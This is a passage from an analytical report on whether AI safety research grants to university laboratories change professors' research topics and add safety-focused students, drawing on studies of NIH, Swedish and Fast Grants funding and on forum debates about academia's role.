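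The figures differ between versions of the work. According to the 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a move of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that it takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", but the online appendix keeps the fourfold increase. According to the 2019 summary, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million, more than the NIH pays through any of its usual grants, to change her work by 30 per cent, a common size of change in the data.

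These are *expected* funds, meaning the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. In one of Myers's samples, scientists proposing their own projects asked for $1.86 million on average and won about half the time, so the expected funds per application were about $940,000. Four times that is about $3.75 million, close to the 2019 figure, though Myers may have calculated that figure differently.

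When Myers compared NIH awards to the same scientist, those from targeted calls were about 22 per cent larger in their first year and 12 per cent larger over their whole life, far short of four times as large. On his estimates, increases this small could persuade only scientists who would barely have to change their research. He still thinks targeted calls may be good value, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

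### A safety grant beside that price

Going by the $4 million figure, the 2017 safety grants were too small to change anyone's research topic much. Percy Liang's first award from Open Philanthropy was about a third of that amount, and the joint award to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan was slightly larger than Liang's.

But biomedical grants are large, and a computer scientist compares a safety grant with the grants available to her. Suppose she could apply for a $500,000 NSF award, the old ceiling for a small grant, with a one in four chance of winning. The application's expected value is $125,000, so by this measure it would take four times that, or $500,000, to buy a step of one standard deviation. A donor who approaches her and is almost certain to pay $1.34 million is offering more than ten times the expected value, which is easily enough.

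The multiple is probably a better guide than the dollar figure, although the one in four chance is only an assumption. The multiple works less well for someone like Yoshua Bengio, whose institute was already well funded. A professor with little use for more money may not change topic even for ten times the usual grant. But Liang's grant, which was to take up about a fifth of his research time, did not require a complete change.

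How far a grant would move professors from their current work matters at least as much as its size. Levine and Dragan proposed to build on robots they already had, which was a small change. Moving the same laboratory to mathematical proofs about AI systems would presumably have taken a much larger grant. If professors respond to safety grants as researchers responded to the NIH's, those most eager to accept will be the ones whose work is already closest to safety, and the grants will change their work least. A donor would have to offer much more to make a bigger change worthwhile.

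It probably takes less money to redirect machine learning researchers than biomedical ones. In one of Myers's samples, 43 per cent of applications to targeted calls involved animals and 60 per cent involved human subjects. He notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A student who moves from image recognition to robustness can usually keep the same datasets, software and processors, and may finish a first paper within months. Her professor still has to learn what others have tried and which questions are worth asking, but she can do much of that by reading.

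Easy switching helps the donor draw a laboratory into safety research, but a laboratory that can take up the subject in six months can also drop it just as quickly.

Myers was surprised that almost no major science funder pays scientists simply to change direction. Funders pay for results, which favours people who can already produce them. The $25,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Liang for planning discussions is fairly close to the kind of grant Myers had in mind.

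### The pivot penalty

A professor who moves to a new topic may also lose recognition. Ryan Hill and colleagues, in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, studied millions of papers and patents. They measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in her earlier ones. New papers had less impact the further the researcher had moved, a pattern they call the *pivot penalty*.

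The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee's report on an earlier version, praised the data and the breadth of the method. It also raised concerns that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, that the rewards might arrive later, and that journals might be a worse basis for measuring distance than fields. The last point matters especially for machine learning, where researchers publish much of their work at a few large conferences that cover almost every topic, so a professor could go from image recognition to robustness without citing a new venue.

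Biomedical evidence suggests that established professors lose less by working outside their specialty. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that a one standard deviation increase in specialisation brings a researcher about 25 per cent more citations per paper. The advantage was smaller for more experienced researchers and for those who published more, but it never became a disadvantage. A senior professor with a large group would therefore probably risk less by trying safety research than an assistant professor would.

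*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning. Those who stuck with their earlier topics published more papers, but after 2013 their work had less impact. The gap in impact grew gradually over the decade. This is a correlation, and the researchers who changed topics may have been more talented to begin with.

It does suggest that machine learning professors were used to changing direction when the first safety grants arrived. But the people who did well were moving towards the most popular subject in the field, while a professor who took up AI safety in 2017 was moving towards a small one. She could expect a smaller audience, at least at first, so the grant had to compensate her for that as well as for the time she spent learning.

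Contacts in the new field seem to make switching easier. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes outside their old discipline faced a penalty in admissions, even before they had a reputation to lose. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the target discipline, a result the study describes as suggestive. Those who switched and enrolled were also less likely to graduate. A safety donor that introduces professors and their students to people already in the field, as Open Philanthropy did with its workshops, may be making a switch easier for much less than the cost of another grant.

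### Whether winners move, and for how long

Myers also tested whether winning a targeted grant changed what scientists later published. To separate the effect of the money from the merits of the applicants, he used differences in funding between NIH institutes. NIH reviewers score proposals in groups based on the type of science, but each proposal competes for the budget of a particular institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of winning because one institute has more money to spend that year.

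Using those differences, Myers found that winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the subject of the call. This is the best evidence that targeted money can change what established scientists study. The estimate is an average over thousands of applications, so it doesn't prove that every winner's laboratory changed.

Both effects faded after four to five years. The average award in his appendix came to 4.8 times its first-year cost, which suggests that it lasted a little under five years, so the change in subject lasted about as long as the money. It seems the NIH would have had to keep paying to keep the scientists working on the new subject.

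Evidence from Britain is similar. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen compared 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched researchers whose funder had set the aims with similar researchers who had proposed their own. Recipients of thematic grants changed their research interests slightly more, but both groups tended to drift back towards their earlier topics when the money ran out.

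If safety grants work similarly, a four-year award buys about four years of somewhat different papers. That may be enough for a donor who wants particular questions answered, but one who hoped to turn a professor into a safety researcher would need to look at what the professor does after the grant ends. Liang is a less useful test because his grant was renewed for another three years, and continued safety work during the renewal could come from conviction or from the second grant.

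### Rejected applicants who moved anyway

In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) examined targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They found that rejected applicants moved towards the subject of the call at a similar rate to funded ones.

These details come from a working paper version, Mancuso and Broström's *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023). It covers 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, several in computing, including software-intensive systems and cybersecurity. The foundation received 1,234 applications and funded 152. Mancuso and Broström trained a language-processing program on titles and abstracts, then measured how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call in the five years before and after it. They matched applicants with similar Swedish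 scientists who had not applied, and used difference-in-differences to compare how the groups changed.

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call (standard deviations) | Extra papers |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants with non-applicants | 0.123 | 1.7 |
| Rejected applicants with non-applicants | 0.116 | 1.6 |
| Winners with rejected applicants | −0.016 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) |

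Mancuso and Broström thought that winners might have written more papers on the call's subject and even more on other things, so an average would hide the change. Output did not clearly differ between winners and losers, which makes that less likely. Junior winners, particularly men, also showed some sign of moving away from the call's subject compared with junior applicants who lost. Senior winners, who are the closer match to an established professor, did not differ detectably from senior losers.

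The study's explanation is that while writing a proposal, applicants read about the subject, think of experiments and find collaborators, and some of them go ahead with other funding if they don't win the grant. If so, much of the effect came from the call for proposals and little from the grants. Open Philanthropy's months of conversation with professors might likewise have had some effect before it paid any main grant.

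Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving toward the subject. A scientist who has become interested in cybersecurity is more likely to answer a call on cybersecurity, and would have published on it anyway. Mancuso and Broström tested for different trends before the calls and found none, but their test would not detect a project that was under way and unpublished. They state in the published version that they do not claim to have definitively separated the effect of applying from the choice to apply. The difference is large for a safety donor, because the call led both winners and losers to do additional research if applying changed what they worked on, but led neither group to do any if they were already moving toward the subject.

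These results conflict with Myers's, but differences between the programmes could account for much of that. Swedish calls such as "Smart Systems" were broad enough to fit much existing work, while the NIH's were narrower. The Swedish study also had only 152 winning applications, so it could have missed a modest effect. Myers had nearly 5,000 applications to targeted calls and a better way of separating the effect of the money from the applicant's merits. His finding that winners change subject deserves more weight in general, but the Swedish calls look more like the safety grants, which covered a broad subject and let the professor choose within it.

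### Words and work

All of this evidence comes from text, so a professor who changes only the wording of her titles and abstracts will appear to have moved towards safety. Such relabelling could account for some of the shift in Sweden. The rejected applicants give some reason to doubt that it explains the whole shift, since they owed the foundation no reports. But they still had to apply to other funders, who may have liked the same wording.

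Researchers can measure relabelling more directly when the spending is recorded in accounts. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) did this in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. China taxed firms' profits at 15 per cent instead of 25 if they met several conditions, including spending a minimum share of their sales on research. The minimum was 3 per cent for large firms and up to 6 per cent for small ones. A firm just below the minimum could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research spending.

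Far more firms reported research spending just above the threshold than one would expect by chance, and their other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the same point. This suggests that some firms were relabelling administrative costs as research, since real research would not obviously reduce those costs. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabelling other costs to these patterns, and estimated that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research spending.

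This estimate shows that relabelling can be substantial without accounting for most of the response. We have no good reason to expect the same share in a university laboratory. The Chinese firms had a sharp threshold to reach, and the tax authority could punish them for lying. Professors have no such threshold, but safety research is defined so loosely that they can relabel a project without lying.

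The method may transfer better than the number. When a firm relabels costs, another category shrinks by the same amount. Similarly, a professor who relabels her vision work should publish more papers described as safety and fewer described as vision, with little change in methods or data. If she hires a new student for safety, the safety papers should increase without the vision papers falling. If there is displacement, the growth should appear in some other subject. These patterns would be hard to detect in a single laboratory but might be visible across twenty or thirty.

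### When ordinary progress counts as safety

Relabelling is easiest when ordinary machine learning research also improves the donor's measure of safety. To investigate how often that happens, Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on a large set of safety benchmarks with their scores on general abilities such as knowledge and reasoning in *Safetywashing* (2024). Scores on many of the safety benchmarks had a strong positive correlation with general ability and with the amount of computing used to train the model.

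On such a benchmark, a laboratory can report progress on safety by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. This can happen without dishonesty. A professor who trains a stronger language model and finds that it gives fewer false answers has a true result to report to her donor, and she may sincerely regard it as safety research.

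A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If more capable systems also make fewer dangerous mistakes, that is good news and worth continuing to measure. The correlation also describes differences between whole models, so it is little help in judging an individual paper. A student could invent a training method that improves a model's safety score without changing its general ability, even on a benchmark where most of the past improvement came from bigger models. To judge her work, a donor would need to compare models of similar ability with and without the method.

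But the correlation is evidence about what would have happened without the donor. Companies spend heavily on making models more capable. If a safety score rises whenever they succeed, it will probably keep rising without any safety grants, and a professor funded to raise it is likely adding a little to work that others already fund. This argument is weaker for benchmarks that measure a neglected problem whose solution requires a capable model.

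Ren and colleagues propose to define safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress in capabilities. A donor that adopted this definition would exclude much of the ordinary work that a broad label allows, so its restriction would constrain more laboratories. It would also reject some useful projects. Research on how systems can recognise their own uncertainty, one of Liang's original topics, might not qualify if larger models did this better, even if nobody else was studying the part of the problem that the donor cared about.

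The definition would also be difficult to apply before the research is done. A professor can say in her proposal that her method will improve safety without improving general ability, but neither she nor the donor can know until she has tested it on several models. The donor could ask for those test results in the final report. They would identify a relabelled capabilities project, but not a genuine safety project that the laboratory had planned to do anyway.

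## Hiring students as the channel

Established scientists are expensive to move to a new subject and tend to return to their old one when the money stops. But a grant could add safety research without changing the professor's interests, by paying for a student who wants to work on safety, picks a safety topic and makes a career of it.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it wanted its Montreal grant to lead to more good technical safety research and more people with deep knowledge of both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. A professor can help with the second goal just by taking on the right students.

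### Four questions about each student

Open Philanthropy expected Percy Liang's four-year grant to support about three graduate students, or about twelve student-years. How many of those student-years were additional depends on whether each student would have got a doctoral place without the grant, whether someone else would have paid for them, and whether they would have worked on safety anyway. For the donor's longer-term aim, it also matters whether they stay in the field.

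It is tempting to treat these as a chain in which every link has to hold, but that gets the arithmetic wrong. The student's safety research would have happened without the grant only if he would have had the place, the money and the interest. If any one of them would have been missing, the grant made the difference:

chance that the research is additional = 1 − (place anyway × money anyway × safety anyway)

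Each probability in brackets assumes that the earlier events happened. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any of these laboratories.

| Laboratory and students | Place anyway | Money anyway | Safety anyway | Additional student-years, of 12 | Stays in the field | Additional researchers, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory, committed students | 90% | 90% | 80% | 4.2 | 70% | 0.7 |
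| Rich laboratory, undecided students | 90% | 90% | 20% | 10.1 | 30% | 0.8 |
| Poor laboratory, committed students | 60% | 40% | 80% | 9.7 | 70% | 1.7 |
| Poor laboratory, undecided students | 60% | 40% | 20% | 11.4 | 30% | 0.9 |

The last column multiplies three students by the chance that their research was additional and by the chance that they stay. This is generous to the donor, because it assumes a student who missed out on a safety doctorate would never have found another way into the field.

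The argument is about students who want to work on safety, but in a rich laboratory those students would probably have done so anyway. Liang's grant cost about $111,000 per student-year. On the assumptions in the top row, it cost about $317,000 per *additional* student-year and freed nearly eight student-years' worth of the laboratory's other money for something else.

Undecided students add more than twice as much research as committed students in the same laboratory, but hardly any more researchers who stay, because more of them leave. The donor gains the most researchers who stay by funding committed students whom nobody else would have paid.

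### Places, supervision or money

Computer science departments are not short of applicants. New doctoral enrolment in computer science fell by 15 per cent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments in the United States and Canada. But doctoral applications in computing to the same departments had risen by nearly 80 per cent since 2022, according to the association's figures.

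The departments that responded received a total of 47,267 applications and made 5,955 offers, or about one offer for every eight applications. An applicant's chances of admission somewhere are much better than one in eight, because most people apply to several places. Only 3,140 new students enrolled, a little over half the number of offers, so many students with one offer probably had another. A student good enough for Liang's laboratory or Yoshua Bengio's would most likely have found a place somewhere, though perhaps with a supervisor who had no interest in safety.

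The reason departments don't make more offers is less clear, but recent evidence from US universities points to funding. The Arizona Daily Star's *U of A reports 1% increase in Ph.D. admissions amid nationwide decline* reports that doctoral admissions at leading research universities fell by 15 per cent between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, and that many universities were reluctant to commit to several years of funding for each new student. At the University of Arizona's public peers, applications from Americans rose by 2 per cent while admissions of Americans fell by 13 per cent, which neither visa problems nor a loss of interest would easily explain.

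These figures cover every subject, not just computing. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports on a federal survey limited to science, engineering and health, in which new full-time graduate enrolment fell by about 10 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If universities lack promises of funding, a private donor who commits to four years of it supplies what they need.

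Supervision is the other possible limit on student numbers. *AI Faculty Shortages*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that US universities probably lack the capacity to teach all the students who want to study AI. CSET found that universities had not created enough new faculty posts to match students' interest. The report covers teaching in general, but a doctoral student needs far more of a professor's time than an undergraduate does. If a laboratory is already as large as its professor can manage, a grant cannot add a student. It can still lead her to choose an applicant interested in safety over one interested in computer vision, and a safety donor should be happy with that.

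Professors may not be reliable sources on which limit applies. *Inequities and misaligned expectations in PhD students' search for a research group* (2023) points out that students have to take a professor's word for it when she says she has no funding, which makes this a convenient excuse for turning someone down. Donors have a similar problem, since a professor might tell them the same thing to attract money.

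### What payroll records show

If money sets the number of students, a laboratory should take on more of them when its grants grow. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, tested this with payment records from 72 US campuses. They followed about 10,200 biomedical laboratories with NIH funding and compared each laboratory's years with more money to its years with less.

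When a laboratory's funding rose by $100,000, about three quarters of the additional direct spending went to employees. But the number of research staff and faculty members rose the most, and larger laboratories had a more professional workforce than small ones. A donor who assumes that more money means more students could therefore be wrong, at least in biomedicine. Machine learning laboratories probably depend more on students, and Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the Liang and Steinhardt grants mention students, which should make it more likely that the money goes to them.

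Sattari and colleagues also counted papers by everyone a laboratory had paid, including those who had since left. An extra $100,000 produced about 0.8 more papers over the following three years, but only about 0.12 more that acknowledged the laboratory's grants. Most of the gain came from papers that did not list the principal investigator as an author. Graduate students published 60 per cent of their papers in the data after the laboratory's last recorded payment to them.

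This is the best support for the idea that a grant works through people. It also suggests that Jacob and Lefgren, who counted the applicants' own papers, missed part of what NIH grants do. But a former student's papers count here on any topic. If a student wrote a safety thesis and then spent ten years on advertising systems, the later papers would look like a large effect of the grant.

The funding in this study did not vary at random, either. The NIH may give more to laboratories that are about to do well, and richer laboratories may hire people who were already more productive. Both problems would make the estimates too high, as Sattari and colleagues acknowledge.

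The timing of postdocs' papers bears on displacement. Their number began to rise a year before the money arrived, and Sattari and colleagues suggest that professors may have been hiring for the new project in advance, using money from another one. This is only a hint, because the estimates for separate occupations are imprecise, but it fits Tham's finding that laboratories with several grants can withstand a gap in one of them.

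Tham notes that some graduate students can also take teaching posts when a grant lapses. A 2002 evaluation of NSF's graduate fellowships found that most fellows attended strong programmes, where their peers also had funding, often from other major fellowships. At a university like Stanford, then, someone else would usually have paid for the student. But that money might have come with different duties, and a student who teaches twenty hours a week writes fewer papers on any subject.

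### Who chooses the topic

The argument also assumes that the student decides what to study. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) reports that science students more often choose a supervisor before a subject, while students in the humanities and social sciences tend to choose the subject first. A student who joined a machine learning laboratory for its famous professor may well take whatever topic has funding. The restriction on the grant would then matter a good deal, but the interest in safety would be the donor's and might not outlast the funding.

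Doctoral students in computer science have some freedom to work without their advisors. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorted researchers by how independent of their advisors they became after graduating. The most independent had written 49 per cent of their doctoral papers with their advisors. The least independent had written 69 per cent with theirs, which still left nearly a third written without them. Students who were more independent during the doctorate tended to be more independent later, but this could be due to temperament as much as to anything a funder can influence.

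A donor might hope to buy some of that independence by paying the student directly. ASU News' *Funding, freedom, flexibility* (2022) credits the NSF's graduate fellowship with letting students choose their university and explore topics that interest them, but the article is a university's celebration of its own winners. An evaluation plan for the same fellowship, published on omb.report, includes a question for professors about whether fellows have more autonomy because their money is not tied to an advisor or laboratory, so the evaluators apparently considered this an open question.

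Fellowships plausibly give graduate students more freedom to choose their research topics, up to a point. Fellows can turn down a topic without losing their stipends, and they cost a professor little to take on. But they still need the professor's time, computers and eventually recommendation, and the NSF fellowship lasts only three years.

Open Philanthropy tried funding students directly on a small scale. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 over two years for the degrees of two AI researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*, which reproduces the grant description. That is about $40,000 per person per year, a little over a third of what Liang's grant cost per student-year, though his grant also supported a professor's research. The scholarships were meant for "value-aligned" people, who are the most likely to have worked on safety anyway.

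### David Krueger and Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's laboratory in Montreal had at least one student committed to AI safety long before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. David Krueger came across deep learning in 2012 through Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures and went to study under Bengio. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was already worried that AI could cause human extinction. He had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it, and he has brought it up at every opportunity since. He says in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that this concern was why he went into AI.

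Krueger may have influenced his professor, Bengio. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online forum thread about the 2017 award, a commenter replying to a question about a rumour of Krueger's part in the laboratory's safety work says it is true. The commenter says Krueger ran AI safety meetups at the institute and played "a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested.

The claim about the meetups is easier to trust, because anyone in the laboratory could have contradicted it and it fits what Krueger says about himself. The claim about Bengio's thinking is much weaker. The commenter gives no source, and readers of a forum about AI risk would enjoy a story in which one of their own persuades a famous scientist. Someone else in the same thread, who remembered Bengio as dismissive three years earlier, credits a Future of Life Institute conference instead.

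Bengio gives yet another account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He says a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book made him more aware of the risk, and ChatGPT then changed his mind about how soon it might matter. He mentions Krueger only in a list of people he thanks. This doesn't refute the commenter, because Bengio was explaining his change of heart in 2023, not the milder interest that led to a grant in 2017. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he puts that interest at "about a decade", which would mean it began before the grant.

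Krueger seems to have been pressing the subject in the laboratory before 2017, and it is reasonable to guess that he had some effect on Bengio. Open Philanthropy also spoke to several of Bengio's students before making the grant. Students' interest in safety may therefore have helped bring the grant about, and it could be wrong to credit the grant for the safety-minded students in Montreal after 2017. Krueger had found a place, support and a safety topic without it.

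Bengio also says that before 2023 he thought it good that some people studied AI safety but was "quite content to continue" his own work on making deep learning systems reason deliberately. The grant ran for four of the years before 2023. If it added much safety research, it presumably did so through the students and his colleagues, which would fit this section's argument.

Bengio's endorsement may also have mattered inside the laboratory. Krueger says that extinction risk was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they mentioned it. A student who shared his worries about extinction but was less willing to risk his career might have worked on safety only because of the grant, even if none of the money paid his stipend.

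### After the doctorate

Krueger did stay, and he is now a professor at the Université de Montréal. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists papers on AI alignment and risk management. But we know his story because he stayed and became prominent, so it is weak evidence of how likely an ordinary student is to do the same.

Most new computing PhDs leave universities. According to the Computing Research Association, industry employed 61.4 per cent of those with US doctorates and known jobs in 2025, about the same share as in 2020. Graduates can work on safety at a company, and some of the best-equipped safety teams are there, but their employer may prefer that they work on products. The 70 and 30 per cent in the table are guesses, and the number of lasting researchers depends on them as much as on everything that happened during the doctorate.

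### A professor whose group is just forming

A new professor's laboratory can be poor for a few years even at the best university, so Open Philanthropy may have funded laboratories like the poor one in the table. In 2019, it recommended $1,111,000 over three years to support Jacob Steinhardt, then an assistant professor at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy said the money would let him fund students to work on robustness, value learning (getting AI systems to learn what people want), aggregating preferences and "other areas of machine learning". The last item could cover almost any machine learning research. At $90,000 a year per student, the grant could support about four students for the three years.

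Four students are a modest addition to an institute like Mila, but they could be most of a new professor's group. A new professor has few existing students to move onto the grant, little other money for the grant to free up, and time to supervise more students. It is therefore much more plausible in his case that the grant determines how many students he has.

The budget theory leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a new professor has $300,000 a year from other sources, all of it movable, and would spend 80 per cent of any budget on safety. A grant of $370,000 a year raises his safety spending by $296,000, or 80 per cent of the grant. In the hypothetical rich laboratory, which spends 15 per cent of its budget on safety, a similar grant raised safety spending by only 15 per cent of its value. The restriction binds in neither case, so the difference comes from the new professor's greater commitment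 to safety.

The same commitment means that money from other funders could do much of what the grant does. If the new professor would otherwise have raised three quarters of the sum elsewhere, he would have spent most of that on safety too, and the extra safety spending from the grant falls to $74,000 a year. A promising assistant professor at Berkeley can expect some success with other funders, and universities usually give new professors start-up money. But he may have to wait for the other grants, and until they arrive he can't promise a place to a student choosing between laboratories this spring.

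## What researchers and critics say would have happened otherwise

The easiest way to find out what a scientist would have done without a grant is to ask the scientist. Two American surveys asked scientists versions of this question, though neither focused on AI safety. People who follow AI safety have also debated the question, mostly on internet forums and with much less data.

### Fast Grants

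In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, which funded COVID-19 research and aimed to decide on applications within 48 hours. They raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants that year, then surveyed the recipients. In *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, they report that 64 per cent of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 per cent said the grant sped it up by a few months.

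A *Nature* news report, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), gives the number of respondents as 80, with 67 per cent saying the research depended on the grant. That is about three in ten recipients, assuming one per grant, though the response rate depends on how many the founders contacted. The 64 per cent would fall to about 20 if everyone who didn't respond would have done the work anyway, and rise to 89 if none of them would have.

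The respondents also had reasons to credit the donor. A scientist who says she would have done the work anyway is telling her funders that they wasted their money, and she may want to apply to them again. Even an honest recipient has to guess which other funders would have said yes. The founders thought it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that the grants brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. That mattered a lot in 2020, but the same speedup would matter much less to a safety donor who had paid for four years of research.

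The survey covered only recipients, although reviewers had received applications from more than 6,000 scientists. This matters because a recipient could truthfully say her project depended on the grant and still have written almost as many papers without it, as applicants who narrowly missed NIH grants did.

Fast Grants accepted only scientists who were already working on COVID-19, so "would not have happened" referred to a particular project rather than to the scientist's choice of subject. Similarly, a machine learning professor could truthfully tell a safety donor that her paper on robustness needed the grant, even if she would otherwise have written a different paper on robustness.

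The founders' experience is one good reason to think such grants can matter at rich universities. They had expected scientists at the best-known institutions to get plenty of money quickly, but a large fraction of their grants went to people at the top twenty institutions, many of whom had little or no other funding when they applied. Leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants for COVID-19. A Yale team developing a saliva test couldn't get money quickly enough from its own school of public health, despite the university's endowment of over $30 billion. These scientists had very little money they could redirect, unlike a professor with large company gifts.

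The survey also asked what recipients would do if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 78 per cent said they would change their research programme "a lot". Most said it would become more ambitious, and 62 per cent said they would work outside their usual field. This suggests that restrictions keep scientists on subjects they would not otherwise choose, which is encouraging for a safety donor. The finding is in slight tension with Tham's evidence that laboratories with several NIH grants could cover a gap in one of them, but a professor may be able to move a postdoc's salary between two related projects without being free to start an unrelated one.

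The 78 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Nature* describes the question as being about unconstrained, *permanent* funding, so some respondents may have been imagining more security as well as more freedom.

### An imaginary grant

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham, whose separate studies of NIH grants appear above, asked a much broader group of professors about money they had not received. They e-mailed 131,672 professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities, but only 4,388 (3.3 per cent) completed the survey. The analysis used the 4,175 respondents who were professors and spent time on research. They came from every major field, and 703 were in engineering, mathematics and related subjects.

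Each professor imagined unexpectedly receiving a grant she could use for any research project. The survey randomly set the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. She then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let her make. The last two columns below apply Myers and Tham's estimates to the full range of sizes and lengths.

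| Change | Share choosing it | Effect of $2 million instead of $100,000 (points) | Effect of ten years instead of two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +8 | +3 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +5 | +2 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −7 | −9 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | −5 | +1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | −1 | +3 |

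Professors clearly favoured expanding their existing work over moving to something less related, since they would have picked each option 40 per cent of the time if choosing at random. Larger grants seemed to strengthen that preference. But Myers and Tham tested ten effects, and after allowing for that number they could confidently distinguish only three from chance: both effects on speed, and the effect of grant size on ongoing projects. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks.

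These effects are small, given that the larger grant is twenty times the size of the smaller one. For the 15 to 30 per cent differences that funders might realistically consider, Myers and Tham estimate changes of only one or two percentage points. They conclude that a grant's size and length probably matter more for who applies than for what recipients do with the money.

The survey asked about a hypothetical unrestricted grant, so it hints that a safety grant mostly funds more of a laboratory's existing research when the restriction doesn't constrain the professor's choices. On a rough measure of planned spending, professors with larger grants also put a smaller share into other people's salaries and a larger share into their own pay and training. That is slightly discouraging for donors who hope a bigger grant will mostly pay for more students.

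Only 3.3 per cent of those invited took part, but this may be less of a problem than it sounds. Respondents' universities had about as much research funding as other professors' universities, and where Myers and Tham could check respondents' salaries, they had mostly been reported accurately. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the incentives and reminders, which let them test whether harder-to-reach professors answered differently about trading a grant's size against its length, and they found little sign of a difference.

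A more serious problem is that hypothetical choices have no consequences. A professor can say she would pursue riskier projects without having to explain a failed one to her students or her next funder. Myers and Tham acknowledge this as a key limitation. When scientists had to make real choices about targeted NIH money, they mostly stayed close to their existing work.

The way a question is asked also affects how willing scientists seem to change subjects. Fast Grants recipients could give several answers, and 62 per cent said they would work outside their field. Myers and Tham's professors had to choose just two, and 33 per cent chose less related work. The groups and questions differ in other ways, but part of the gap probably comes from scientists who would like to work on a new subject but care more about other things.

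### How much does ordinary academic work contribute?

A donor judging what a safety grant adds also needs to know how much useful safety research professors produce without one. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, argues that they produce a great deal. Its author, a PhD student who disclosed this as a conflict of interest, compared academics in neighbouring fields with the much smaller group of people in or near the effective altruism movement who worked explicitly on safety.

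The post argues that some research on making AI more capable also makes current systems safer, and that some of this research will help make much more advanced systems safer too. Universities employ so many AI researchers that even a small overlap adds up to a lot of useful work. Its examples include adversarial training, which makes a system more robust by training it on attacks, and inverse reinforcement learning, one of Sergey Levine's older subjects.

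The post estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. A roundup of explicit safety research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. The author assumed that neighbouring academic work was 80 per cent less effective than dedicated work, so five academics would equal one safety researcher. On that assumption, about 550 academics, or 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the total, would match the 110. If neighbouring work were 98 per cent less effective, it would take about 5,500 academics, or about 6 per cent.

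The headcounts are rough evidence. The discount and the overlap between fields are guesses, as the author more or less says, and the conclusion depends on them.

A commenter whom others in the thread call Buck thought the penalty should probably be larger. He argued that alignment needs really focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with its core problems. He also had the impression that most people doing safety research at universities had supervisors without very smart thoughts on long-term alignment. The post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and Buck named two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more important to him. The post's author replied that the nine were just things they had happened across.

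Buck's view of supervisors may be right, but it is an impression, not based on a survey of them or an assessment of their papers. The comparison of nine contributions with two is slightly better evidence, though it depends on a casual list. Buck roughly estimated that the safety community did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value, which leaves about 30 per cent for everyone else, and that is not negligible. He also gave the author about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right, so they disagreed less than their argument suggests.

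*The role of academia in AI safety*, another forum post, argues more strongly for universities. It claims that the field needs machine learning experts rather than volunteers, and that the problem will not be solved without academia. This is also an opinion, though a plausible one.

Both sides' views give a donor some reason to doubt restricted grants to established professors. If ordinary academic work is already useful, the professor's robustness papers have value, but she would have written many of them without the grant. If Buck is right, there is less existing safety work for the grant to displace, but the extra papers it pays for may be of little use. The grant is most useful if the professor has good ideas about safety and has lacked the money or time to pursue them. Open Philanthropy seems to have believed this about Percy Liang, but nobody on either side of the forum dispute tried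 to estimate how many such professors there were.

### The MIT grants

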